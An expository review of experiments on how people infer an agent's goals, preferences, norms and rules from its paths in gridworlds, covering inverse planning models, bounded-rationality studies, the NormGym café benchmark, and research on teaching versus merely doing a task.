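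Much like the orange tile, the gap was a shortcut the agent could have taken. When an alien went around a wall that had a gap, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while its latest moves fit both goals equally well. An alien heading for B would have saved steps by going through the gap. Going around a solid wall was no evidence against B. So people took into account a route the agent had passed up, as an observer of the orange detour has to do.

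In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete paths to a single visible goal and then judged which of two paths the same alien would take from a new starting point. Some aliens went out of their way to pass through the same unmarked cell each time. This experiment comes closest to testing whether people infer a rule, since always visiting a certain cell first is much like following an obligation. People expected the alien to visit the cell again, and expected it more strongly after longer detours and more examples. They did not expect it when an obstacle was enough to explain the bend in the path.

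Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings with four models, which made different assumptions about the agent. The table gives the correlations.

| Assumption about the agent | Current goal | Earlier goal | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may visit another cell before its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
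| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Some models other than the best ones also correlated very highly with people's judgements. A crude model that used only the last move reached 0.96 in the first experiment, because on most paths it gave nearly the same answers as the more elaborate models. It failed mainly on the paths where the agent's earlier choice at the gap mattered. The best model also changed between experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of explanation that suits what they see. They found that in each experiment, the assumption that best matched people's judgements also best explained the aliens' movements.

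The formula with β treats every inefficient move as random noise, but people make mistakes for reasons. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied whether observers allow for this. Twenty people saw 16 trajectories through a gridworld in which an agent tried to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In some trajectories the agent planned too few steps ahead, and in others it took a few wrong steps and corrected itself. Participants picked the gem or gems they thought the agent most likely wanted. The average judgements of the 18 people in the analysis correlated at 0.87 with a model in which the agent plans only a little way ahead and sometimes slips.

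The simpler model can fall short when an agent's mistake puts its goal out of reach. In one trajectory, the agent wanted the red gem but used a key on the first door without collecting the two other keys it needed, so it got stuck at the next door. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, but the simpler model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without a key. On trajectories where the agent only took some wrong steps, the simpler model matched people slightly better.

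A second experiment, with 27 of its 32 participants included in the analysis, gave a correlation of 0.86. An agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people concluded that it was trying to spell "pear", while the simpler model favoured "reap" because that word was fewer moves away. Both experiments tested inferences about goals, but mistakes also matter when inferring rules. If a robot walks onto orange and straight back off, an observer who allows for mistakes may conclude that it has a rule against orange and forgot to check the floor.

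People also use information that the cost of a path leaves out. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. They recruited 100 people and excluded five. Before the player moved, participants chose a target that the player could reach over one that it could not 61% of the time. After seeing some moves, they relied mostly on those, and to a lesser extent on how long the player had paused. An experiment on hidden rules that assumes a prior of 0.5 for every rule and ignores hesitation may therefore compare people with an observer who starts from different beliefs and has less information.

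People did much worse in other studies. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, asked 200 online workers to infer which of two goals an agent was heading for on a 6×6 grid. Each worker judged 25 paths. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A Bayesian observer that assumed an optimal agent matched the workers' answers in only 50% of cases. A version that had learned from how people actually move on such grids matched them in 58%.

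This seems to conflict with the correlations of 0.97, but the two studies measured different things. Baker and colleagues stopped the animation at informative points and averaged all participants' ratings. Averaging can hide a lot of noise. Suppose 60% of people choose A whenever the model favours A, and 60% choose B whenever it favours B. The group's average then follows the model perfectly, although each person is right only slightly more often than by guessing. The paths in the study by Yu and colleagues were probably also less clear, since people did better in another of their experiments when the agent had learned to make its goal obvious. Inverse planning seems to be a good model of what a group concludes from a well-chosen path, but it seems to predict poorly how often one person will be right about an arbitrary path.

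### When the right answer may not be on the list

All these calculations assume that one of the candidates is right. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates even when none of them explains the path well. Suppose the robot on the simple map ignores both sensible routes and wanders for twelve steps without touching orange. If this is the only route besides those two, the probability that orange is forbidden is 0.89, the same as after the six-step detour. Yet most people would suspect that the robot was broken or doing something else.

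*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) allows for this suspicion by adding one more candidate, an unknown agent that might do anything. This candidate has a low prior and gives every possible behaviour the same small probability. In the robot example, suppose its prior is 0.1 and it gives equal probability to twenty routes. After the six-step detour, the candidate's probability falls to about 0.01, so the observer can ignore it. After the twelve-step wander, it rises to 0.80, and the probability that a known rule forbids orange drops to 0.18.

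An online experiment tested the idea with an office robot on a grid. Participants were told that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, but could also have other tasks. The map included a plant and a bin that the instructions never mentioned. One group saw the robot take a roundabout path that, under the rules of movement, left it unable to reach the mail. An observer who considered only coffee and mail would have had to conclude that it wanted coffee. Of the 30 people analyzed in this group, 27 said it wanted neither. Another group saw a more natural path to the coffee, and 28 of 31 identified the goal correctly.

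Mentioning other tasks was not enough to make people doubt the list, since those who saw the natural path hardly doubted it. But no group saw the roundabout path after being told that coffee and mail were the only possibilities, so it is unclear how many people would have doubted the list if other tasks had not been mentioned.

Two other experiments measured surprise. In one, 22 people rated the same kind of detour on two maps. They found it slightly more surprising when the robot had passed up more good routes (8.2 against 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, p = 0.04). In the other, people were about equally surprised by a path that fitted two known goals and a path that fitted only one, but with just over 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

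An observer who doubts the list then has to come up with other explanations. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, using a version of the block-stacking task with no list of words. They told 100 participants only that the agent was spelling an English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 words were possible. Participants typed in guesses and removed them as the agent went on.

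The model that best matched people's guesses tracked only two candidate words at a time. It generated words that would complete the letters already stacked, and dropped a word when the agent's next moves did not fit it. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, its overlap with people was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for an exact calculation over all the possible words. The difference is small, and even two halves of the human group overlapped by only 0.44. People also tended to stick with early guesses that later proved misleading.

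If people infer rules in the same way, the number of possible rule sets becomes a problem. Three colours give eight rule sets, which a person could write down, but ten colours give 1,024. A perfect observer would consider all of them after every path. Someone who considers only two may never think of the right one, even if the robot's path rules out every other rule set.

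## How well do people recover rules from ordinary paths?

No published experiment seems to have varied both the instructions and the kinds of rules while people watched a robot cross gridworlds and said which full rule set it followed. Ho and colleagues asked observers about all three tile colours, but instead varied whether the walker was trying to teach. The evidence on ordinary paths, meaning those an agent takes simply to get somewhere, comes from studies of related questions, in which people had to infer a social norm, a preference for grass over rock, a favourite gem, or the goal of a learning program.

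People can infer norms from behaviour in settings they know. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) tested what laypeople infer from social scenes, and a Bayesian model predicted their conclusions very well for both obligations and prohibitions. As with the goal studies, a good fit doesn't show how often people are right, and the participants could draw on norms they already knew. The paper recommends that later experiments use a more alien environment, where people have no idea what the norms might be.

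### Arbitrary norms in a simulated café

*NormGym* is such an environment, and its human results, from November 2026, come closest to a direct test of rule identification. Its designers wrote 50 norms with no practical purpose, such as leaving only by the left door. Each participant joins a café of simulated customers, nearly all of whom follow one of these norms, and does a task such as taking a seat and then leaving. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X for one turn. At least one customer doesn't know the norm, so participants can see violations.

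After 200 turns, the participant does new tasks, some in the same café and some on an unfamiliar map, such as a library or a bank. A task counts as a success only if the participant finishes it without violating a norm. The designers chose the starting points and goals so that the shortest route always breaks the norm, and a planner that ignored the norms scored 0%. Participants therefore can't comply by accident, as the three-colour robot's viewer could with blue.

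Fifty participants each tried two norms from a random selection of 25. The examples in the table come from the full list of 50 norms.

| Kind of norm | Example | Norms people tried | Success, same map | Success, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by the left door | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 5 | 100% | 80% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 8 | 88% | 100% |
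| Allocation | Leave by the door for your shirt colour | 6 | 67% | 67% |
| All | | 25 | 88% | 88% |

These figures are the best performance on each norm, not the average, because the researchers only wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. A hundred attempts on 25 norms is about four per norm. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 88% of the time, so the result is compatible with most people failing. The differences between kinds of norms are also uncertain, since in a group of six norms, 67% and 100% differ by only two norms.

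The participants also had more evidence than a path, because a red X shows directly that a move is off limits. People watching the three-colour robot get no comparable signal. Most participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both other people's violations and their own. The AI models learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, inferred a rule that agents must keep their distance from customers in another group. It kept this rule while other customers broke it 173 times without getting an X, and dropped it only when it got an X itself. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of tests on the familiar map, but that is an average, so it can't be compared with the 88% for people.

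### Turns and forced crossings

Observers in the 2017 experiment by Li and colleagues saw a robot's path through a park of grass and rock and had to work out which terrain the robot preferred, if either. They had no red X to help them. The researchers wanted to know which parts of a path people learn from, and focused on two.

An inflection point is a cell where the robot changes direction. These usually come in pairs, because a robot that turns up to get around a rock soon turns right again. The paper's abstract describes a compromise point in terms of the proportion of preferred to non-preferred cells on the path, but the formal definition is narrower. At a compromise point, the robot enters a cell even though a neighbouring cell would have given it a better immediate reward, because doing so makes the path as a whole better. For instance, if a band of rock runs through the park from top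 to bottom, even a robot that prefers grass has to step onto rock to reach the other side.

The robot had a terrain preference on six of the 16 maps. Its path on these maps had zero, two or four inflection points and either zero or four compromise points. When there were four compromise points, they made up a fifth of the path. Half of these robots preferred rock, so assuming that grass is nicer to walk on didn't help participants. After each path, participants set a slider for each terrain, from "strongly avoid" to "strongly prefer", and drew the path they expected the robot to take on a new map.

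The table gives the average score for the drawings, where 1 is the best possible.

| Inflection points | No compromise points | Four compromise points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues don't report what a person would score by ignoring the terrain, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose the best route takes 24 steps, all on preferred terrain, and a straight line takes 20, half of them on avoided terrain. If each step costs 1 on preferred terrain and 10 on avoided terrain, the straight line costs 110 instead of 24 and scores 0.22. So people apparently learned something even from the least helpful paths.

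The first pair of turns helped a lot. A second pair added nothing when there were no compromise points, but raised the score from 0.62 to 0.72 when there were four. Li and colleagues suggest that one pair is enough to show which of two terrains a robot prefers, and they leave open whether more turns would help or overwhelm people when there are more terrains. The slider results were similar. On a scale up to 2,000, where higher numbers mean more certainty about the true preference, two turns raised the average from 1,530 to 1,860, and adding compromise points lowered it to 1,544.

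Compromise points probably mislead people because a forced crossing looks like a choice. A viewer who sees the robot walk over rock may conclude that it doesn't mind rock, when every other route would have crossed more of it. Participants in Baker and colleagues' experiments avoided a similar mistake, since they didn't treat a detour around a solid wall as meaningful. But a solid wall is easy to see, while recognizing a forced crossing in the park requires comparing whole routes. Li and colleagues didn't compute what an ideal observer would conclude, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from people's mistakes and how much from weaker evidence.

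Li and colleagues offer a possible reason why compromise points made people more confident even as their drawings got worse: someone who has never seen the robot cross rock may not know what it would do if it had to. That doubt would be reasonable, since the robot might have a hard rule against rock. After seeing a crossing, people may have become more certain that it had no such rule but less accurate about how strongly it preferred grass.

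Forced choices also caused problems in a simpler task. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, 100 people watched four walkers, each on three grids. They then judged, true or false, whether each walker preferred the pink goal to the yellow one and whether it had realised it could pass through the notches. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each question.

For three of the walkers, 98% or 99% of participants got the preference right. For the fourth, who preferred pink but hadn't noticed the notches, only 70% did. On two of the three grids this walker saw no way to reach pink and went to yellow instead.

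Yet the paths contained evidence of the fourth walker's favourite colour, because participants knew that walkers always pick their favourite if it seems reachable. On one grid the walker could reach pink without using a notch, and went there. If yellow was also within reach on that grid, this choice shows that the walker preferred pink, and that pink must have seemed inaccessible on the two trips to yellow. Some of the 30% who answered wrongly may have just counted the trips. A program that ignored the possibility of unnoticed notches also inferred, with great confidence, that the walker preferred yellow. So people can find a set of paths hard to interpret even when it contains all the information an ideal observer needs.

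### Rules that aren't there

On the other ten maps in the park experiment, the robot had no preference and turned for no reason. Li and colleagues still varied its turns and the amount of grass and rock on its path to see whether people would infer a preference.

The drawings scored 0.99 when the robot went straight across an even mix of terrain, and between 0.83 and 0.86 when it made four turns and stayed mostly on one terrain. A high score is weak evidence on these maps, as noted earlier, but a low one is more informative. Because every tile cost the same, an average of 0.83 means the drawn paths were roughly 20% longer than necessary, or about four extra steps on a 20-step route. Carelessness can't explain this, because the same people drew nearly perfect paths after watching the straight one. They seem to have made detours to suit a preference the robot didn't have.

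The researchers also compared two kinds of turn. In the first, the robot turned away from one tile and onto another of the same terrain. In the second, one tile was grass and the other was rock. People did slightly worse with the second kind, by up to four hundredths of a point, presumably because turning from rock to grass seems to have an obvious motive, so an accidental pattern can suggest a rule.

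The slider results are less consistent. Certainty about the right answer, which was now "no preference", fell from 1,434 on the plain straight path to 658 on the most misleading one. But it was highest, at 1,918, on straight paths that lay mostly on one terrain, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. Confidence in the drawings was 4.24 out of 5 after the plain path and about 3.3 after the paths with the most turns and an uneven mix, so people had some sense that their evidence was weaker.

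Some of these paths might also have misled a fair observer. If a robot spends 80% of its time on grass in a park that is half rock, a preference for grass is a reasonable guess, even if it is wrong. A turn from grass to grass doesn't justify that guess.

The interviews in *Can you see how I learn?* give some idea of what people come up with when they aren't given sliders or a list. Nine people, five of whom had studied some reinforcement learning, watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, on grids of 4×4 and 8×8 cells. Participants thought aloud, and the interviewer asked only what they thought was going on in the agent's brain and why it was doing what it was doing.

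The researchers sorted the 264 statements by theme. Twenty-three were about the agent's goals, 36 about its knowledge, 50 about how it made decisions and 18 about how it learned, and the rest fell outside these themes. Some people said the agent's goal was to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward function didn't include safety. This inference is understandable because falling into a hole ends the attempt, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit also learns to avoid holes. Its path then looks just like that of an agent rewarded for safety.

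Others saw a plan in the agent's movements. One participant described a system of one step down and one right, then two down and one right, then three down. An agent that is still learning makes many moves just to try them out, so there may have been no system. The researchers suspect that observers thought the agent's behavior was more deliberate and strategic than it was. They admit that asking about its "brain" and showing it as a humanlike figure may have encouraged this.

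Free-form answers can be hard to interpret, too. One person said the agent was trying to avoid the ice, but the agent walks on ice. They may have meant the holes or misunderstood the game completely.

For the follow-up questionnaire, 34 people watched three clips of a cleaning robot and three of a robot arm, each learning its task. Participants first read what each robot was supposed to do and what it got rewards for. After every clip they had to answer a question about the robot's goals, whereas the earlier answers were spontaneous. They still named goals that were not in the reward function. The arm had to push a box of medicine to a target, and its reward depended only on distance and delivery, but one participant said that it wanted to place the box safely for the patient, who was mentioned only in the task description.

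Neither part of the research included a count of how many of the goals were wrong, and one investigator did most of the sorting. The research therefore shows that people attribute goals to a learning agent that it doesn't have, but not how often. Participants were better at judging progress. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over the three clips, and they correctly noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead at first and the arm was ahead later.

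### Copying as evidence of what people inferred

Researchers can also observe whom people choose to copy instead of asking them questions. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, 150 adults collected coloured gems on a grid. Each participant had one of two sets of gem values and knew what three of the gems were worth. Two simulated agents went first, one with the same values as the participant and one with different values. Participants could work out which was which from the gem each agent chose.

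For 72 of the participants, the game then hid everything except the cells around them. They knew the gems' values but not their locations, and they could see only which way each agent had gone. On both maps, 63 of the 72 (87.5%) followed the agent that shared their values, compared with 50% for guessing. The next two maps were fully visible but had new gems of unknown value. On the first of these, 50 of the 72 took the path of the agent that had shared their values before, and on the second, 55 did.

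The other 78 people had a harder problem. They watched two new agents choose gems alongside the original ones, then had to decide which of the new agents to copy. Someone who reasons well will think, "The first agent likes what I like, and the third chooses the same gems as the first, so I should follow the third." On the first map 52 of the 78 did so, but on the second only 41 did, which is no better than chance.

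Some of these people must have picked the right agent by luck. If everyone either knew whom to follow or guessed, then 75% knew whom to follow when the locations were hidden, 39% and 53% when the gems were new, and 33% on the first map with new agents. The 33% falls to 5% on the last map.

The researchers think many people were curious about the gem they hadn't taken on the previous map, and had little reason not to try it since it was the last round. People probably hadn't suddenly forgotten what they had learned.

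Copying can make people look better at inferring rules than they are. Participants may have followed the agent they thought was more skilled, without considering whether it shared their values. The instructions said that the agents were equally capable, but many people wrote that they had followed the one that preferred high scores, which could refer to its skill or its values. Only 16 of the 78 participants described reasoning from old agents to new ones. Those 16 scored 155 points on average, compared with 135 for the others.

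The design of a newer set of experiments, *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), could help with this. Participants look for treasure on 12×11 maps and lose one point for each step of another agent's path they watch. In one experiment, the agents differ in both expertise and goals, so researchers can see whether people treat differences in expertise differently from differences in goals.

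People who copy an agent may not have inferred anything about its preferences. *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference From Demonstrations* tested whether people learn from paths by working out the penalty for each kind of cell or by copying what the agent did in similar surroundings. After five demonstrations on a 7×5 grid, the 17 participants steered about as well on a new layout as on the familiar one, and a model that infers penalties generally matched their moves better than a copying model. Copying was the better explanation for only 19 of 224 routes on the new layouts, and 16 of those were on maps with more than seven kinds of features. However, the researchers had picked the demonstrations to be informative, so people might copy more after watching ordinary paths.

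Earlier research found more copying. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), people predicted an agent's moves on a grid and then explained how they had done it. One wrote, "I looked at what they did in the squares around it". Another tried to imagine the most logical move for the agent, and several said they guessed. Someone who used the first method on the three-colour robot would know that it goes up in front of the orange cell, but might not know what it would do if the orange cell were somewhere else.

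### Is it the people or the paths?

It would be a mistake to rank these studies by how well people did, because they measured such different things.

| Study | Hidden from participants | What participants knew | How they answered | Score from guessing or ignoring the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NormGym* | One arbitrary norm | Their own task, and who got a red X | By acting under the norm | 0% |
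| Li and colleagues | The preferred terrain, if any | Nothing about how the researchers made the maps | Sliders and a drawn path | Not reported |
| *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* | The preferred goal, and whether the walker noticed the notches | How walkers choose a goal | True or false | 50% |
| *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* | Which agent shares their values | That agents are equally capable but may differ in preferences | By copying an agent | 50% |
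| *Can you see how I learn?*, interviews | Goals and way of learning | The basics of reinforcement learning | In their own words | None |
| *Can you see how I learn?*, questionnaire | Way of learning | The robot's task and rewards | Ratings and written answers | None |

Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and they show that accuracy depends heavily on the path. In the park, when the robot had a preference, the same 90 people scored from 0.51 to 0.81 depending on the path they had seen. The same 100 people were right about one walker 99% of the time and about another 70%.

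People differ too, but the size of the difference is harder to estimate. In the park experiment, the standard deviation of the scores for a given kind of path was between 0.18 and 0.24, which is large compared with the gap of 0.30 between the best and worst paths. But each person drew only one path for each kind, on a randomly assigned test map, so some of the spread must come from differences in map difficulty and some from luck. Researchers would have to show everyone several paths of each kind, then check whether people who did well on half of them also did well on the rest, to find out whether some people are consistently better.

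Some of the difference between people is probably due to effort. In the gem experiment, the 53 participants who mentioned choosing at random earned 131 points on average, while the others earned 156. The researchers attributed this to people misunderstanding the task or not caring about it. If so, the results underestimate what an attentive observer could infer, and a supervisor with a stake in the outcome might do better.

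Others may understand a rule but make mistakes in following it. *NormGym* tested for this in an AI model by telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm. Its success on the familiar map rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. *NormGym* did not run this check with people, so we can't tell whether the norms that every participant failed were hard to infer or hard to follow.

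All of these experiments also gave people less to infer than the three-colour robot does. People usually had to find one norm or preference, while the robot has a separate rule for each colour. If people judged each of three rules correctly 98% of the time, as they did for the easier walkers, and their errors were independent, they would get the whole rule set right 94% of the time. At 70% per rule, the figure for the fourth walker, they would do so only 34% of the time.

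## How do instructions change what observers infer?

Participants read instructions about the agent before they see its first path. Those watching the three-colour robot might read that it responds only to floor colour, that it knows they are watching and is trying to teach them its rules, that its wheels sometimes slip, or that they will have to steer it across a new map afterwards. Such details affect which rules participants consider, whether they think the agent is teaching or merely crossing the map, how competent or well-meaning they think it is, and what they have to do with their answer. Any of these instructions could change what participants conclude from the same six moves.

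Most gridworld experiments give everyone the same instructions, so their results can't show how much the wording mattered. The exception is teaching, which Ho and several collaborators studied for years using the orange, purple and cyan tiles described earlier.

### Doing a task and showing it

In the 2016 experiment by Ho and colleagues, half of the walkers had a partner to teach. These walkers had a reason to show clearly what the colours meant, because the partner would use the lesson on a different grid and the walker would receive the partner's points as a bonus.

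The people who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it walked through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth across the border between two safe colours. They revisited cells 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups earned about the same number of points because this task had no penalty for extra steps. People might have done less teaching if every move had been penalised, as it is for the three-colour robot.

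People also taught when they hardly needed to. In another experiment, 59 people walked to one of three possible goal cells. The end of the path shows which cell was the goal, but people with a partner to teach still approached the goal from the more informative side on 1.82 of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for people with no one to teach.

Ho and colleagues then gave the coloured-tile paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program. It recovered the rewards better from the showing paths, even though it modelled every walker as only doing the task. So a teacher's path can give more evidence even to an observer who doesn't know anyone is teaching.

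### How teacher and learner reason about each other

The model behind this work starts with an ordinary observer, one who uses inverse planning and assumes that the agent only wants to complete its task. A teacher imagines how this observer would react to each possible path, and favours the paths that would lead him to the right rules:

P(path | rules, teaching) = P(rules | path)^α / Z

Here P(rules | path) is the probability the imagined observer assigns to the true rules after seeing the path, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α (alpha) is 0, the teacher picks a path at random. As α grows, she comes closer to always picking the most informative one. A learner who knows that the agent is teaching can apply Bayes' rule with these path probabilities in place of the ordinary ones.

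Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example with two equally good routes, one over grass and one over pavement. The learner knows that pavement is allowed and thinks there is a 50% chance that grass is too. A walker who may use the grass and isn't teaching takes each route half the time, so if she takes the pavement, he should lower the probability that grass is allowed to about 33%. A teacher who may use the grass would favour it, because crossing it shows the learner that it is allowed. With the model's parameter α set to 2, she would take the grass 90% of the time. If the learner knows this and sees her take the pavement, he should lower the probability to about 9%.

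The same reasoning can make a path informative about a rule that it doesn't test. Suppose that if the three-colour robot had been free to enter blue and had wanted to teach, it would have taken the longer route over purple and blue 80% of the time. An observer who believes the robot is teaching, and sees that it didn't take that route, should raise her probability that blue is forbidden from 0.50 to 0.83. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that it is teaching, she should raise it to about 0.63. If the robot was not teaching, its path gave her no good reason to become more confident about blue.

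Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, revised the model so that the teacher also cares about the task. After each move she gets the usual points plus a bonus:

κ × (the rise in the observer's probability for the true rules)

κ (kappa) sets how much the teacher wants to teach. She can weigh losing two points on a dangerous tile against what the observer would learn from seeing her step there. The revision also explains extended back-and-forth movements, because crossing a safe tile again can raise the observer's probability a little further. In the 2016 data, when people were showing, the teaching model fitted significantly better for seven of the eight rule sets than a planner that ignored the observer. When they were doing, it fitted significantly better for only one.

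### Telling observers that the agent is teaching

Ho and colleagues showed the 464 recorded paths to new participants, who saw one path each. Only some were told that their partner "is trying to show you which colors are safe and dangerous". Both groups included people who saw showing paths and people who saw doing paths, so some observers were told they had a teacher when they didn't, and others had one without being told. Two people watched each path under each instruction, so the design called for 1,856 observers. They won or lost 5 cents for each colour they judged.

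| Change | Odds of judging a colour correctly | Confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The walker was showing instead of doing | 1.5 times as high | 3.3 points higher |
| The observer read that the walker was teaching | 1.14 times as high | 3.6 points higher |

The first two figures are increases in the odds of a correct answer, not in accuracy as the paper describes them, because they come from a logistic regression. If an observer would otherwise be right 75% of the time, a showing path would raise that to about 82%, and the instruction would raise it to about 77%. The effect of the instruction only just reaches statistical significance.

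Reading one sentence raised people's confidence about as much as watching a better path did, but it improved their answers far less. The grass example suggests a possible reason. A learner who sees the walker on the pavement will guess that grass is forbidden whether or not he thinks she is teaching, so believing that she is teaching changes only how sure he feels.

The experiment showed no clear sign that a false instruction did harm, even though it could lead people to find a message in an ordinary path. The instruction's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of path, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Perhaps people who expected a lesson paid more attention.

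The averages may also hide a bigger effect, because they pool results over every colour and path. By the reasoning above, an instruction about teaching should matter most for colours the walker never touched, like the robot's blue, and much less for colours whose rules are already clear from the path.

In the second experiment in *Communication in Action*, the hidden information was a physical property instead of a reward. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a walker over the next tile, which strong jumpers did three times out of four and weak ones once in four. Walkers lost 10 points for landing on a red tile. When people were showing, they jumped more often and took more jumps that could land them on red. A risky jump is good evidence that the jumpers are strong even when it fails, because a walker who thought they were weak would have been less likely to try it.

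In *Communication in Action*, 320 observers then watched 16 rounds each and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Showing paths more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. Telling observers about the teaching had no detectable effect on accuracy or confidence. The paper attributes this to observers choosing between only two possibilities, instead of eight, and to the paths leaving little for interpretation to add. The uncertainty around this result is wide enough to include an effect as small as the one in the first experiment, so the two experiments don't really conflict.

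Observers may also recognise teaching without being told that the agent is teaching. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed people a moving dot that stood for a person walking, and asked whether the walker was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. Paths looked more communicative the further they strayed from the shortest one (a correlation of 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication), and also when they repeated a movement. When borders on the map could explain the same movements, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7.

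The showing paths on the coloured tiles had plenty of loops and detours, so many observers may have worked out for themselves what the instruction told them. This is a guess, because Royka and colleagues didn't test whether people learned any rules from the movements.

A similar cue has made more of a difference with young children. *Communication in Action* reanalyses a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman, in which an experimenter who was tidying up put a block on some paperclips, and the paperclips stuck to it. The children then got blocks that looked the same but weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the experimenter had first said "Look, watch this" than if the experimenter had placed the block deliberately but without addressing the children. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. Putting a block on paperclips does not help tidy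 a table, so the best explanation was that the experimenter wanted to show something. A walker on a grid, by contrast, is always also heading for a goal, which gives observers another explanation for most of its moves.

### When the learner assumes the wrong kind of demonstrator

There are two ways to be wrong about teaching. A learner can take a teacher for someone who is merely doing a task, or take someone who is merely doing a task for a teacher. Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake leads to a result at least as bad as the first, under fairly general assumptions. Performance in the four possible pairings runs from best to worst as follows, with ties allowed:

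1. A teacher, and a learner who expects teaching.
2. A teacher, and a learner who expects ordinary behaviour.
3. An ordinary demonstrator, and a learner who expects ordinary behaviour.
4. An ordinary demonstrator, and a learner who expects teaching.

The proof takes three steps. By definition, a learner who expects teaching does at least as well with a teacher as any other learner would. Also by definition, a teacher helps the ordinary learner at least as much as an ordinary demonstrator would. Finally, the ordinary learner does at least as well with an ordinary demonstrator as a learner who expects teaching would.

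In the grass example, a learner who misses the lesson is not sure enough that grass is forbidden, while one who imagines a lesson is too sure of it. The proof requires only that the demonstrator's attempts to teach don't make things worse for the ordinary learner, so she doesn't have to be a perfect teacher.

Milli and Dragan then tested simple Bayesian learning programs on the human paths from 2016, counting an answer as correct only if the program identified all three colours. As the proof predicts, using a program designed for teaching on people who were just doing the task gave worse results than using one designed for ordinary behaviour on people who were teaching. Surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the program designed for teaching did slightly worse than the one designed for ordinary behaviour, though the difference was not significant.

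One reason is that people who try to teach don't all behave as the teaching model predicts. The ordinary model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those showing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated demonstrators who taught only 70% of the time, the program designed to learn from teaching fell to 90% accuracy, while the ordinary program was hardly affected. That drop is too small to explain the result with real people, so their teaching must also have differed from the model in ways the simulation left out.

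Giving the program a more accurate model of how people teach didn't help either. A model can be better at predicting paths from rules and still be worse at inferring rules from paths. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example in which one of two explanations is true twice as often as the other, but the learner treats them as equally likely. A less accurate model of behaviour happens to compensate for that error.

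All of this concerns programs that commit fully to one assumption about the demonstrator. A person who has read one sentence about their partner probably commits less, which may be another reason the false instruction did not obviously harm the human observers.

### Working out rewards or copying moves

The teaching model assumes that the observer is trying to explain the path. Two studies mentioned earlier compared explaining the path with copying what the agent did in similar surroundings. Their instructions differed in ways that may have affected their results.

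In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues gave 147 people a summary of an agent's behaviour and had them predict its actions in nine new situations. About half saw a 9×9 grid with five tile colours, each worth a different reward. The others saw bars showing the blood-test results of a simulated HIV patient, for whom the agent chose treatments. The researchers disguised the disease and the drugs.

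They also chose the examples in two ways. For a reward learner, they chose short stretches of path that ruled out as many wrong reward functions as possible. For an imitator, they chose single moves that would help a program predict the agent's other moves by similarity. Each participant saw only one of these summaries.

| Task | Described working out rewards | Described copying | Accuracy with examples for a reward learner | Accuracy with examples for an imitator | Guessing |
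|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 27% | 15% | 37% | 38% | 20% |
| HIV patient | One person | 78% | 33% | 45% | 25% |

On the HIV task, most people copied, and they did better with examples that suited copying. On the grid task, most explanations were too vague to classify, and the choice of examples made no difference. But the 20 people who described working out rewards were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. The strategy may not have caused this difference, since people who understood the task better may have been more likely to think about rewards.

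The grid task also shows that people can be told which features matter to an agent and still explain its behaviour by others. Participants had read that the agent navigated only by tile colour and had passed a quiz on the instructions, but some explained its moves by position, for example by saying that it was trying to get to the centre of the screen.

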